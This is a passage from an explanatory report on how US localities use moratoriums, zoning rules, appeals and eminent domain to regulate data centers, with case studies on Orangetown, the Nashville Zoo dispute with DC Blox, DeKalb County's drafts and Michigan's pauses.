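The planning board imposed its own delay before the town board passed the pause. On 8 July, the planning board voted unanimously to require an environmental impact statement for the expansion, according to Traster, in *A Positive SEQRA Declaration On DataBank’s Expansion Plans In Orangeburg*. SEQRA, New York's environmental review law, requires a full statement when a project may have at least one significant harmful effect. DataBank had hoped to avoid having to prepare one.

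AKRF told the planning board it was still concerned about energy use, air quality and noise. It also brought up climate change, possible eagle nests and nearby disadvantaged communities. DataBank plans 21 diesel generators that could each run for up to 148 hours a year. It offered a 100-foot planted buffer and said the building would be 300 feet from the nearest home, though one speaker disputed the company's measurements.

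The Orangetown Planning Board's vote means DataBank cannot get approval until the environmental review is complete, but the company can still prepare the impact statement, answer the objections and ask for a decision. Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Planning Board Requires Environmental Impact Study for Data Center Expansion* (2026) therefore overstated the vote's effect by describing it as "halting the project indefinitely."

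The town board held a public hearing on 25 August, then approved a six-month pause on applications for new data centers and battery storage. Matt Heinlen, whose home in Old Tappan, New Jersey, would border the expansion, said he was not against data centers, but "everywhere is not an appropriate place for a data center." He objected that the expansion would be beside the reservoir and close to homes, WAMC reported.

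WAMC also cited a draft environmental impact statement showing that the project would remove 0.1 acres of wetlands and 2 acres of forest. In July, DataBank's team had told the planning board that the project would not affect wetlands. A tenth of an acre is small, but the board should ask the company to explain the difference.

The review could take six months to a year (Gillis, 2026, *Orangetown Board approves moratorium on new data center applications*). Counted from the August vote, it would end between late February and August 2027, so it may delay DataBank longer than the pause would have. Rosen also said the county's planning department had opposed the application, so the town's planning board would need a supermajority to approve it.

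Including DataBank in the pause could still have helped its opponents by giving the town time to change its zoning before the planning board voted. The town can still make those changes during the environmental review, since AKRF's contract includes new zoning text and maps. Residents who want stricter rules for DataBank can check whether the new zoning exempts applications filed before it takes effect.

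Some opponents have turned to the state. In Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Passes Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), Rockland County legislator Beth Davidson said the governor's order covers data centers drawing at least 50 MW and would not stop the expansion.

### One application filed in both places

Suppose a company owns industrial land in Orangetown and in unincorporated York County. On the same day, it files complete site plans for identical 20 MW data centers on the two sites. The table shows how the filing date would change the result, assuming York County's February rules were properly pending and the council later adopted them.

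| Filing date in 2026 | York County | Orangetown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Staff review it under the old by-right rules. If they approve it before 13 July, the company has a vested right. | The planning board reviews it, and the August pause does not apply. |
| 2 March | The company needs a special exception. The pause stops the project if the county has not approved it by 13 July. | The same as for 2 February |
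| 1 July | Staff must hold the application from 13 July. | The same as for 2 February |
| 1 August | Staff cannot accept it. | The planning board can still review it. |
| 1 September | Staff cannot accept it. | The town will not consider it until the pause ends, which should be in February 2027. |

The two places differ most on 1 August, when York County would turn the company away but Orangetown would let it apply, more than seven weeks after the town board first discussed a pause on 9 June. Orangetown gave developers 11 weeks between that meeting and its final vote. It could have reduced the risk of a rush of applications by making the pause cover every application filed after the meeting, or at least after it advertised the hearing.

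Filing early would protect the company more in York County than in Orangetown. Suppose both governments approved its site plans on 1 June, but it had not applied for building permits by the end of the year. In York County, it could normally rely on its approval until June 2028, despite the pause. Orangetown's pause would not apply to it either, but the town could pass stricter zoning in January. Unless the new law exempted approved projects, the company might have to comply with it because it had not yet done substantial work under a valid permit.

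## Stopping one proposed project: the data center beside the Nashville Zoo

In Nashville, the mayor, a council member and the zoo all tried to stop the developer DC Blox from building a data center next to the zoo. The council paused permits, wrote new zoning rules and authorized the city to take the land, while the zoo appealed to a zoning board. On 3 December 2026, the board ruled that the project must meet the new rules, which don't allow a data center that close to a zoo. DC Blox can still challenge the ruling in court.

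### A small data center on a sensitive site

DC Blox, an Atlanta company, says it has 23 data centers in operation or development (WPLN, 2026). It wants to demolish two office buildings in Grassmere Park, a business park beside the zoo. It would replace them with a single-story, 10 MW data center of about 69,200 square feet, according to *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo* (Bavto, 2026). NewsChannel 5 reported that an earlier plan covered more than 202,000 square feet and up to 50 MW, so people at a hearing could quote very different figures for the same project.

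The data center is probably too small to be called "mega" at either 10 MW or 50 MW. The 10 MW version would have less than 1% of the capacity planned in Hill County, Texas. Running at 80% of capacity, it would use about as much electricity as 6,700 average US homes, and the 50 MW version would use as much as 33,000. The company's stated cost of more than $700 million probably covers more than the 10 MW building, which would cost about $300 million at the Maryland ratepayer advocate's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt.

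At least two dozen data centers already operate in Middle Tennessee, including Meta's 900-acre site in Gallatin, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. The phone insurer Asurion once used the Grassmere property itself for offices and a data center.

The building's distance from the animals matters more to the zoo than its size, because a small data center next door can be louder in an enclosure than a huge one several miles away.

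### What the zoo fears and what the evidence supports

Zoo officials say the data center would be about 50 yards from some enclosures and that its noise and light could harm roughly 3,000 animals. They consider clouded leopards especially vulnerable and fear that noise could disrupt breeding, according to Particle.news' *Nashville Zoo Files Appeal to Block DC BLOX Data Center Next Door*. The zoo has a successful breeding program for the species. It also keeps Amur leopards, fewer than 200 of which remain in the wild, Fortune (2026) reported.

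Research on zoo animals supports the general worry. Owen and colleagues followed two giant pandas at the San Diego Zoo for four years and reported in 2004 that the pandas showed more signs of agitation and stress when their surroundings were louder. Wielebnowski and colleagues found in 2002 that clouded leopards on public display had higher levels of stress hormones than those kept out of public view. Clouded leopards therefore seem sensitive to disturbance, but crowds are a different kind of disturbance from a steady hum, and neither study involved a data center.

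The data center's equipment would be about 25 dB quieter at half a mile than at 50 yards if its sound spread like that of a small source. Its loudness at 50 yards would depend on the cooling system, the generators and any barriers. The zoo and the company could measure sound in the leopard enclosures for several weeks now, then model what the data center would add, including at low frequencies. If leopards bred well while Asurion ran its data center on the site, that would support DC Blox's case, provided the equipment was similar.

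DC Blox says the project can safely coexist with the zoo. It has offered concessions on noise, lighting, emissions and water, and promised "sound mitigation, buffers and barriers," according to NewsChannel 5's *Data center rules, rejected MOU*. These measures are reasonable, but neighbors could enforce them only if they were written into a permit or contract. Zoo chief executive Rick Schwartz replied that a data center this close to vulnerable species "has not been proven safe." Whether DC Blox has to prove the project is safe depends on whether it can build by right or needs a special exception.

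Opponents also raise concerns about a wild animal, the endangered Nashville crayfish, which lives in Mill Creek and its tributaries near the site. In a letter to the city and DC Blox, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that noise and light could change how the crayfish breed, which could violate the federal Endangered Species Act. The groups would probably need evidence specific to this stream and building to stop construction on that basis.

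### Six tools against one building

The table compares the tools that the city and the zoo used or considered. Nashville and Davidson County share one government, called Metro, so the same council controls zoning and can vote to take land.

| Tool | Legal basis | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on permits | The council's zoning power | Staff time and the risk of a lawsuit | It ends, and a developer with vested rights may escape it |
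| New zoning rules | The council's zoning power | Drafting, hearings and enforcement | They may not reach an application that a developer has already filed |
| Zoning appeal | State law and the zoning code, which let people challenge a zoning official's decision | Legal fees | A court can reverse the board |
| Eminent domain | The government's power to take property for public use if it pays for it | The market value of the land, plus legal fees | It is slow, and a court has to accept the public purpose |
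| Agreement with the developer | Contract law | Accepting that the company will build something | Both sides have to agree |
| Endangered species claim | The federal ban on harming protected species | Lawyers and scientific experts | Harm is hard to prove before construction |

### From a petition to a seven-hour hearing

The council was working on data centers before the zoo's campaign gained momentum. On 2 June, it advanced a bill by council member Rollin Horton to regulate them and sent it to the planning commission for review. Courtney Johnston, whose district includes the Grassmere site, filed a bill late for a pause until 1 November at the latest. Flynn (2026) reports in *Data Centers & Planning Commission* that two members objected, which was enough under the council's protocol to keep the bill from being heard.

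The zoo's petition began on 5 June. It had more than 350,000 signatures around 9 June, when a pause passed its first council vote 26–1, according to Ground News' *Metro Council Advances Temporary Data Center Moratorium Amid Nashville Zoo Controversy*. It reached 540,000 by 8 July and 563,000 by 23 July. The petition had no legal force, and because anyone could sign it, the total is a poor measure of how many Nashville residents opposed the project. But the petition probably helps explain why the council, which would not hear the pause on 2 June, passed it so easily on the first vote a week later.

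Also in the second week of June, the zoo filed its appeal with the Board of Zoning Appeals. The appeal drew much less attention than the petition but mattered more.

On 11 June, hundreds of people came to the planning commission's hearing on Horton's bill, some waiting outside in 93-degree heat. NewsChannel 5 reported that Joy Henningsen, a Nashville physician, raised concerns about carbon emissions, noise, light and electronic waste. Many speakers wanted rules for the whole county, and Fisk University's plan for a data center on its campus had also attracted opposition.

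The Metro Council's public hearing on 7 July lasted seven hours, according to *Metro Council Moves Forward With Crackdown on Data Centers* (Akers, 2026). Nearly 200 people spoke in favor of restrictions. One of them, Rita Pfeiffer, thought the proposed rules would not be enough and asked why the city was "reactively drafting rushed policy because of public outrage." The council advanced four measures that night: two bills from Horton, Johnston's pause and a proposal by Mayor Freddie O'Connell to acquire the land.

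A few hours before the hearing, DC Blox announced that it was discussing environmental safeguards with Mayor O'Connell and the zoo. O'Connell called this "divorced from reality" and suggested the company was trying to disrupt the votes. The exchange made a settlement less likely, although the company kept trying for one.

### What the council passed on 21 July

The council unanimously approved both the zoning rules and the pause on 21 July. The rules ban data centers above 500,000 square feet, about seven times the size of the building DC Blox now proposes. Smaller ones need a special exception and a public hearing. The rules also direct data centers to heavy industrial areas and keep them half a mile from homes, schools, parks and other sensitive places, according to BTW Media. Horton said this buffer covers the zoo. The rules therefore block the Grassmere project because of its location.

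Other parts of the ordinance control how a data center operates:

- Operators can burn fossil fuels for power on the site only in a defined emergency.
- At least 15% of a data center's energy must be renewable, with incentives for developers who reach half.
- Cooling must use a closed loop.
- Developers must prepare plans for emergencies and power failures.
- Operators must report their water and power use and publish a compliance report every year.
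- Noise limits apply.

Some of these rules are weaker than they sound. For example, closed-loop cooling does not guarantee low water use. Council member Clay Capp, who added the renewable energy requirement, wanted the city to define renewable energy itself because Tennessee had legally classed one fossil fuel as renewable. WPLN reported that the city's definition includes solar, geothermal and batteries. But batteries only store electricity, so the city will need to check where an operator gets the electricity to charge them.

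The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy also asked the city to cap backup fossil fuel generation at 25 MW. A cap would help if an operator interpreted "emergency" too broadly, though it would not have restricted a 10 MW building much. Richard Massey, an activist from Memphis, wanted mandatory environmental impact studies.

The pause ran for 133 days, until 1 December, a month past the latest end date in Johnston's first bill. Johnston said it gave the council time to refine the rules. Before the vote, WPLN had reported that the pause would be moot if the zoning rules passed, but it helped the zoo by keeping DC Blox from getting demolition and building permits while the zoo's appeal was pending. The board was expected to hear the appeal in August but did not rule until December. If the company had spent those months building under valid permits, its claim to finish the project would have been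 much stronger.

### The offer that the zoo rejected

DC Blox bought the land for $23 million about a week before the vote. It then proposed a memorandum of understanding to the zoo, under which the company would build the 69,000-square-foot data center, give up its larger expansion and return part of the property to the zoo for future development. The zoo's board held an emergency meeting on 23 July and unanimously rejected the offer.

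If the parties had written the offer into a binding restriction on the land, it would have limited the site permanently, even if a court later ruled that the new zoning did not apply. But it would also have left a data center close to the leopards, and the zoo had just won a unanimous council vote. By December the refusal looked sensible, though the zoo could still end up with a data center next door and no extra land.

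Before refusing, a zoo or neighborhood group in the same position could ask for more, such as a noise limit measured inside the nearest enclosure and the right to make the operator shut down equipment that exceeds it. DC Blox would have had more reason to accept such a limit in July, when its legal position was uncertain.

### Why the mayor wanted the land

Unlike the other tools, eminent domain doesn't depend on which zoning rules apply. A developer with a vested right to build still has to give up the land if the government lawfully takes it and pays for it. On 4 August, the council voted 27–5 to let Metro negotiate for the 23.49-acre site or go to court if talks fail. The vote did not transfer the property. It had less support than the zoning rules, which had passed without opposition.

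The price is uncertain. DC Blox paid $23 million for the property, but NewsChannel 5 reported that the county had previously assessed it at about $37 million. A court would try to determine the fair market value, which depends partly on zoning. Land may be worth far more if a company can build a data center on it by right, so a ruling that the new rules apply could lower the price for the city. DC Blox could object that Metro had changed its own rules to push down the price.

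The city would also have to show a public purpose, and the company would probably argue that the real purpose was to stop its project. O'Connell's statements would help the company, since he called DC Blox "completely unfair" to the community when he defended the use of eminent domain.

A federal appeals court in New York considered a similar argument in Brinkmann v. Town of Southold (2024). The town had tried to stop a family from building a hardware store, then took the land for a park. The court ruled 2–1 for the town, reasoning that a public park is a public use and that judges should not look for a hidden motive behind it. The decision does not bind courts in Tennessee, which is in a different federal circuit and has its own limits on eminent domain. But it suggests that Metro would be safer with a funded plan for a park than with a general wish to keep the land from DC Blox.

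Few smaller governments could afford this approach. Nashville might have to pay $23 million to $37 million, plus legal costs, to stop a 10 MW data center. That amount would use up most or all of the $36 million general fund in Chester County, South Carolina.

### DC Blox's federal lawsuit

DC Blox sued Metro in federal court on 11 August, asking the court to strike down the new data center ordinances and award damages. In its complaint, the company calls the pause "a targeted attack" and quotes O'Connell and Johnston as evidence that they wanted to stop this project in particular. It also claims that Metro treated another pending data center application differently, according to Techstrong IT.

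That second claim could be more damaging. Local governments often write a rule after an unpopular proposal exposes a gap in the code, and this alone does not make the rule unconstitutional. But equal protection requires a reasonable basis for treating similar applicants differently. If Metro froze DC Blox's permits and kept reviewing a rival's, it would need to explain why, for example by showing that the rival was further along in the approval process.

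A judge largely dismissed the lawsuit on 7 October and refused to block the pause while the case continued. The judge found DC Blox inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company had 21 days to clarify its position (Byrom, 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*). The ruling did not decide whether Metro had acted lawfully. Another hearing was due on 1 December, the day the pause ended.

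Metro recently lost a related argument in the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee. A developer planned to turn a vacant building into apartments, which the zoning allowed by right, but the planning commission put an indefinite hold on the property. On 14 August, the court held that the owner could bring a takings claim without waiting longer for an answer, according to Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog by lawyers on the winning side. The owner still has to prove the taking. DC Blox's position is weaker because its pause had an end date, but a city that delays a by-right project without setting one risks a similar claim.

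### Warehouse, office or data center

The zoning appeal depended on whether DC Blox had secured, before 21 July, a vested right to use the old rules. Tennessee law on vested rights is more favorable to developers than the law in South Carolina or New York. WPLN reported that a recently amended state law lets a developer claim these rights by filing for a permit before the local rules change.

Metro's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, sided with DC Blox, writing to the board on 10 November that the city could not apply the new legislation to the project. He had first classified the project as an office, after early discussions with the company in March, and then as a warehouse, after receiving floor plans on 17 July. The old zoning allowed both uses. Hargis described the plan as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers," according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium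 Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

DC Blox also pointed to the site's industrial zoning and its earlier use as a data center. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoo Data Center Fight Heads to Zoning Appeals Hearing* (2026) reported that Metro's codes department had said the application was complete.

Johnston, who filed her own appeal alongside the zoo's, argued that an incomplete application should not lock in the old rules. Otherwise, she said, developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim vested rights. Her general point is good, because a law that protected any sketch would let companies reserve the old rules for projects they had barely designed. But it is harder to apply here, because even if the application was incomplete until the floor plans arrived on 17 July, the council did not vote until 21 July. Opponents would need to show that important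 documents were still missing on the day of the vote.

Opponents may have a better argument in the dispute over the "warehouse" label. A warehouse stores goods, while a data center runs servers all day and needs cooling and backup power. If the old zoning did not allow that use, the application never complied with the rules in force when the company filed it, and filing early would not help the company. The company can answer that officials often have to fit a new kind of building into an old list of uses. Hargis wrote that the project would have counted as a data center if the new legislation had been in effect, which suggests that the old code had no such category.

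The board heard both appeals on 3 December. It ruled that DC Blox could not proceed under the old rules, according to *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026).

### What a court appeal would decide

DC Blox can ask a court to review the ruling, according to Elliott in *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*. In Tennessee, a party normally has 60 days from a zoning board's order to do so. The court would decide whether the board followed the law and had evidence for its decision, not whether the data center is good for Nashville or safe for leopards.

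Judges generally defer to a zoning board on facts, such as which documents the company had submitted by 21 July. They interpret state law for themselves, so DC Blox's best chance is to argue that the board misread the vesting statute. The statute is hard to apply. In a dispute over two tall buildings in Nashville, a trial court held that new zoning ordinances had given the developers vested rights. An appeals court found that the trial court had misapplied the law, as Judge Usman explained in *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*. The developers still won on other grounds.

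If DC Blox wins, Metro would have to review the project under the old rules. With the pause over, the city would have little power to refuse permits for a building that met the code, and eminent domain would become its main way to stop construction. If DC Blox loses, it could build the data center only if the council changed the half-mile rule or the board granted relief from it. State law lets zoning boards make special exceptions, but only under the conditions the ordinance sets. The company could also redesign the site for another use or sell it to the city, possibly for less because of the ruling.

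## Writing permanent rules before the pause ends

Nashville had permanent data center rules in place more than four months before its pause ended on 1 December. DeKalb County, Georgia, began its pause in July 2025 and spent a year drafting rules, but its commissioners unanimously rejected the fourth draft on 23 June 2026. They have since extended the pause to March 2027.

### What to have ready

If a pause expires with no new rules, the old code applies again. In DeKalb County, staff alone would then have decided applications for data centers on two light industrial sites. "Those applications would not have any public hearing," commissioner Ted Terry said in December 2025, according to WABE's *DeKalb County considering regulations on data centers* (2025).

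By the last day of a pause, a local government therefore needs rules that have taken effect. It also needs a policy for any applications it held during the pause, an application form that collects the right figures, and someone qualified to check them. Hill County's checklist, for example, requires developers to pay for the county's own engineers.

The local government must also follow the required steps when adopting the rules. The Current (2026) reported that three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, claim in a lawsuit that commissioners skipped a required hearing on the zoning rule that cleared the way for OpenAI's data center. Small counties can share the work of drafting rules. Staff in Durham County, North Carolina, are working with a regional council on a model ordinance and expected a draft by December.

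### Size classes and districts

DeKalb's December 2025 draft divided data centers into four classes:

- **Minor:** under 20,000 square feet
- **Medium:** 20,000 to 100,000 square feet
- **Major:** 100,000 to 500,000 square feet
- **Campus:** more than one building, with at least 500,000 square feet in total

In industrial districts, minor and medium data centers would have been allowed by right, while major ones and campuses would have needed a special land use permit. This reserves hearings for the largest buildings, but floor area doesn't reliably indicate how much power a data center uses. At the density of 30 MW in 21,000 square feet, a 90,000-square-foot data center would draw about 130 MW and still be allowed by right. Adding a limit in megawatts would prevent this.

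Adopted ordinances are often stricter. Nashville bans data centers above 500,000 square feet and requires a special exception for smaller ones. Loudoun County, Virginia, ended by-right approval in March 2025, and York County, South Carolina, moved to require special exceptions in its industrial zones. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers above 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute. Case-by-case review gives officials more control, but it takes more staff time and makes outcomes harder for developers to predict.

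The effect of a size cap also depends on what it measures. DeKalb's June 2026 draft capped campuses at 1 million square feet of disturbed land, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). That is about 23 acres, including roads and parking, and a two-story building with 1 million square feet of floor space would cover half of it. Anyone who read the cap as a limit on floor area would have expected much larger campuses.

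### Distance from homes

Early drafts of DeKalb's rules required 500 feet between a data center and residential property, or as little as 300 feet beside a major road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that two commissioners wanted 1,000 feet. The June draft set the distance at 750 feet, while Nashville adopted a distance of half a mile.

The table estimates the effect of each distance. The sound figures assume a small source in open air. The last column assumes a square 155-acre site with homes along all four sides.

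| Required distance | Where it comes from | Land ruled out around one home | Sound compared with 500 feet | Land left for the data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | DeKalb's early drafts | 18 acres | Same | 59 acres |
| 750 feet | DeKalb's rejected June draft | 41 acres | 3.5 dB lower | 28 acres |
| 1,000 feet | Two DeKalb commissioners | 72 acres | 6 dB lower | 8 acres |
| Half a mile | Nashville's ordinance | 503 acres | 14 dB lower | None |

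Increasing the required distance from 500 to 750 feet would reduce the noise slightly but halve the land available on this site. A noise limit protects neighbors' sleep more directly, but distance is much easier to check and also helps with light and generator exhaust.

### Noise and generators

A noise assessment is of little use without a limit to compare it with. The limit should state the decibel level, the weighting, the place of measurement and the period. DeKalb's drafts required an assessment, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026) reported in June that officials had not confirmed the exact limits.

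For example, an ordinance could allow 50 dBA and 65 dBC at the nearest residential property line, averaged over any hour of the night. A 70 dB hum at 63 hertz would meet the dBA limit but exceed the dBC limit. The town would need to measure existing noise first, since a limit below the level of local traffic would be almost impossible to enforce.

Nick Newkirk, a commissioner in Bulloch County, Georgia, played a 60-decibel noise for his colleagues at a meeting, similar to levels he had measured near the Colossus 2 data center, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). A short demonstration like this gives people a sense of the volume, but not of what it is like to hear the noise all night.

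Nashville's ordinance allows on-site fossil-fuel generation only in a defined emergency. State regulators usually control emissions, so local rules are legally safer when they cover generators' location, noise and testing hours. Testing rules involve a trade-off between how long the noise lasts and how loud it is. If a site tests each of its 40 generators for half an hour a month, testing them one at a time makes 20 hours of noise, while testing them all together takes half an hour but is about 16 dB louder.

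### Water, power, screening and removal

DeKalb's draft required developers to submit plans for water, energy, stormwater, sewers, lighting, trees and transmission lines, but these would be forecasts. Nashville also requires operators to report their actual water and power use every year. A council can go further by making the forecast a limit in the permit, with a penalty for exceeding it, though the operator would then have less freedom to expand or change its cooling system.

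The December draft also required closed-loop cooling, and Terry said it banned evaporative cooling. The ban would do more to protect the water supply, but it would also increase electricity use.

Screening usually means walls, earth banks or trees. DataBank, for example, offered Orangetown a 100-foot planted buffer. Trees hide a building but do little to reduce a low hum. They also take years to grow, so an ordinance should set their height at planting.

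A decommissioning rule requires the owner to remove equipment and clean up the site when a data center closes. The owner may be bankrupt by then, so the rule should require a bond or other financial guarantee. If removal would cost $12 million today and costs rise by 3% a year, it would cost $21.7 million in 20 years, and a bond fixed at $12 million would cover 55% of that. The county could update the amount every five years, although the operator would pay more for the larger guarantee.

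### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract between a developer and a residents' group, the local government or both. The developer promises things such as local hiring, noise monitoring or money for a park. Brookings recommends these agreements as one way to make projects more transparent. Terry wanted DeKalb's ordinance to require them.

Requiring developers to make payments as a permit condition carries a legal risk. In Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024), the US Supreme Court held that permit conditions set by legislation are subject to the same constitutional test as those imposed case by case. Under that test, a condition must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A county could reasonably charge a developer for damage caused by the developer's trucks, but a compulsory payment for an unrelated sports center would be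 harder to defend. A developer can agree to more in a genuinely voluntary contract.

The agreement should bind any future owner and say who can enforce it. Residents should compare the payments with any tax break. A community fund of $500,000 a year would not make up for $10 million a year in lost taxes.

### How DeKalb ended up without rules

DeKalb County paused data centers on 8 July 2025 because its zoning code didn't mention them. Planning staff warned that without rules, data centers could open in unsuitable places (DeKalb County, 2025). In November, the planning commission backed the draft rules 5–0, with one abstention (DeKalb County, 2026).

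The Board of Commissioners kept postponing its decision. On 16 December, Terry proposed a 12-month pause to allow an independent environmental and health study. The proposal failed 3–4, and commissioners instead extended the pause to 23 June, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). In January they put off the vote on the rules until May, after Commissioner Robert Patrick urged them to wait for state legislators, according to PRISM DeKalb's *DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12* (2026).

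On 9 June, with two weeks of the pause left, Terry asked to extend it by another year, and Commissioner Michelle Long Spears suggested nine months. WABE reported that the county attorney told commissioners to listen to staff about how much time they needed. The board voted 5–2 to extend the pause by 100 days, until 30 September.

Staff then produced a fourth draft, which had been public for less than a week when commissioners considered it on 23 June. At least a dozen residents spoke against it and nobody spoke in favor, according to Williams (2026), in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*. Some wanted no data centers at all, while others said they hadn't had time to read the draft. Williams reported that the draft would require a special permit for data centers above 20,000 square feet, but WABE put the threshold at 100,000.

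Commissioners voted 5–2 to defer the draft rules until 11 August. Later that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Patrick moved to reconsider, and the board unanimously rejected them. Davis Johnson said that she and the public wanted the rules denied, while Patrick gave no reason.

Three commissioners had argued for regulation earlier in the meeting. "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them," LaDena Bolton said. She had a good point, because county staff had been treating data centers as a communications use, which industrial zoning allowed by right. But the county could have fixed that with a short amendment that defined data centers and required a special permit for them, then continued to debate distances and noise before passing a complete ordinance.

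In July, commissioners voted 6–1 to extend the pause through March 2027. The county had held nine public hearings by then. Terry voted against the extension because it left the study to the office of the county's chief executive rather than an independent body, according to WABE's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium to 2027 amid regulatory debate*. King (2026) reported in *DeKalb County considers environmental impact study on data centers* that officials were still considering on 6 October whether to commission an independent study.

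Two other metro Atlanta counties extended their pauses in August. Cobb added 180 days, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026). Cherokee, which had no data center ordinance, more than doubled its pause, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026).

### The lawsuit over DeKalb's old code

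Shadowbox Studios bought 155 acres in DeKalb in 2021 for a film studio, then decided to build a data center there. It applied to change the site's use in March 2026, during the pause, and county staff refused to process the application. In its appeal to the county, included in DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026), Shadowbox cites three written assurances from county planners between June 2023 and February 2025 that the zoning allowed a data center.

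The company sued for $30 million in August (WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*, 2026). A second company also says planners promised it the right to build (WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center*, 2026). In September, the zoning appeals board upheld the rejection of Shadowbox's application, although one member said the courts should settle the dispute (95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock*, 2026).

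In Barker v. Forsyth County (1981), Georgia's Supreme Court held that an owner can gain vested rights by spending substantial sums while relying on existing zoning and officials' assurances. But in Brown v. Carson (2022), it found that a planning director who had only confirmed the existing lot-size rule had given no such assurance. Shadowbox argues that its case is different because the code did not address the question and planners had to interpret it. The county says the planners' messages created no vested rights.

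Shadowbox's distinction is reasonable, but some of its spending may not count. The company says it has spent about $36.7 million since July 2024, which may include money it spent after the pause began. It spent about $22 million of that before the third assurance in February 2025, clearly before the pause. If the county had defined data centers in 2023, it could probably have avoided this dispute.

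### Passing rules in stages

Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, adopted its first data center rules on 7 April 2026 and immediately asked its planning commission to draft more. The second set would cover energy and water plans, size, clustering, community benefits and decommissioning, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose their priority for power in an emergency.

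Nashville passed its rules and its pause on the same day, seven weeks after the council first advanced the zoning bill. When the pause ended, the city could resume accepting applications under the new rules. The ordinance has weak points, but the council can amend it. DeKalb would have to apply its old code if its pause ended or a court struck the pause down.

A developer might avoid the second set of rules by applying before it takes effect. The first set should therefore require a special permit, so that officials can attach conditions to any project proposed in the meantime.

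### Do pauses need to be longer?

Brookings argues that pauses can't replace oversight. A pause may calm residents for a while, but it won't improve projects already under way or slow national demand for computing power. Brookings wants governments to use a pause to gather data, hold public meetings and negotiate with companies, and then to require audits or regular reporting. It also warns that broad bans could harm the digital economy.

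Campaigners worry more about rushed studies. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, which wants a national moratorium, told Prism (2026) that stronger pauses last longer and require detailed research into local effects. "We don’t believe that these studies can be hurried," he said, warning that rushing them would lead to the wrong policy. The AI Now Institute recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part.

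DeKalb's experience gives some support to both. It had a long pause but still lacked rules, which fits Brookings' argument that time alone is not enough. But residents had asked for an independent study, and commissioners rejected a 12-month pause, ending in December 2026, that would have allowed one. The county instead chose shorter extensions that will continue its pause until March 2027, and in October it had still not commissioned the study.

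A longer initial pause can therefore make sense if the county also orders a specific study with a deadline. But some DeKalb residents would oppose a data center even if a study found little harm, and commissioners will eventually have to decide how much weight to give that view.

### When strict rules amount to a ban

At a DeKalb town hall, resident Erin Parks asked the county to set standards so high that no data center could meet them. Terry said commissioners and staff did not believe a permanent moratorium would be legal. Bolton warned that if the county banned data centers and lost in court, it would "lose all of our rights to regulate." That probably overstates the risk, since a county could normally write new rules, but the company that sued might win the right to build.

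Under the US Constitution, courts usually uphold a zoning rule that is reasonably related to public health, safety or welfare. State law can be stricter. In Georgia, Barrett v. Hamby (1975) lets an owner defeat a zoning restriction by showing that it significantly harms the owner and has little relation to the public good. Michigan prohibits by statute the exclusion of a land use for which there is a demonstrated need.

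Pennsylvania courts also look at a rule's practical effect. In Township of Exeter v. Zoning Hearing Board (2009), the state's highest court treated a township's 25-square-foot limit on billboards, far below the standard size, as a ban. A data center developer could make a similar argument against a very low size limit, although the town might reply that it still allows smaller data centers that other companies operate.

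A county can test its rules on a map by marking the districts that allow data centers, removing land too close to homes, and counting the remaining sites that are large enough and could get power. If three of 40 industrial sites remain, the county can show that it still allows data centers somewhere. If none remain, a court may treat the rules as a ban even if the ordinance lists data centers as a permitted use. The county should also keep evidence for each limit, such as a noise study that supports the required distance from homes.

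Some governments have considered an explicit ban. In September, Bulloch County commissioners voted 4–3 against one, leaving in place a pause due to end on 31 December. Monroe Township, New Jersey, passed a ban in April. The developer Hexa Builders sued local officials for $300 million in June after they denied its application for a 1-million-square-foot data center and a warehouse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By mid-July the case had moved to federal court.

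## Acting where the state legislature has not: Michigan and the statewide bills

Michigan communities can pause data centers, but state law limits their power to ban them entirely. At least 52 communities had passed pauses by 29 June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). That was about twice the 25 WKAR (2026) had confirmed in late February. State legislators had proposed a statewide pause but not passed one. They had already approved a tax exemption to attract data centers.

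### What Michigan communities decided

Officials across Michigan were weighing data centers' water and electricity use against jobs and investment, and two townships reached opposite decisions. Lowell Township, outside Grand Rapids, rejected a pause on 18 May. The next day, the board of Meridian Township, east of Lansing, voted unanimously for a six-month pause (Michigan Public, 2026).

Lyon Township passed a 180-day pause in May, after officials approved Project Flex, a planned campus of 1.8 million square feet. Craig Kreutzberg, who organizes opposition there, objected to the project's water use and wanted data centers kept miles from homes.

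In early June, Allen Park's planning commission denied a site plan for a 26 MW data center after postponing the vote three times, according to *Michigan Data Centers* (Davidson, 2026). Michigan law requires a community to approve a site plan that meets its zoning ordinance, so the strength of a denial depends on the written standard that the plan failed to meet.

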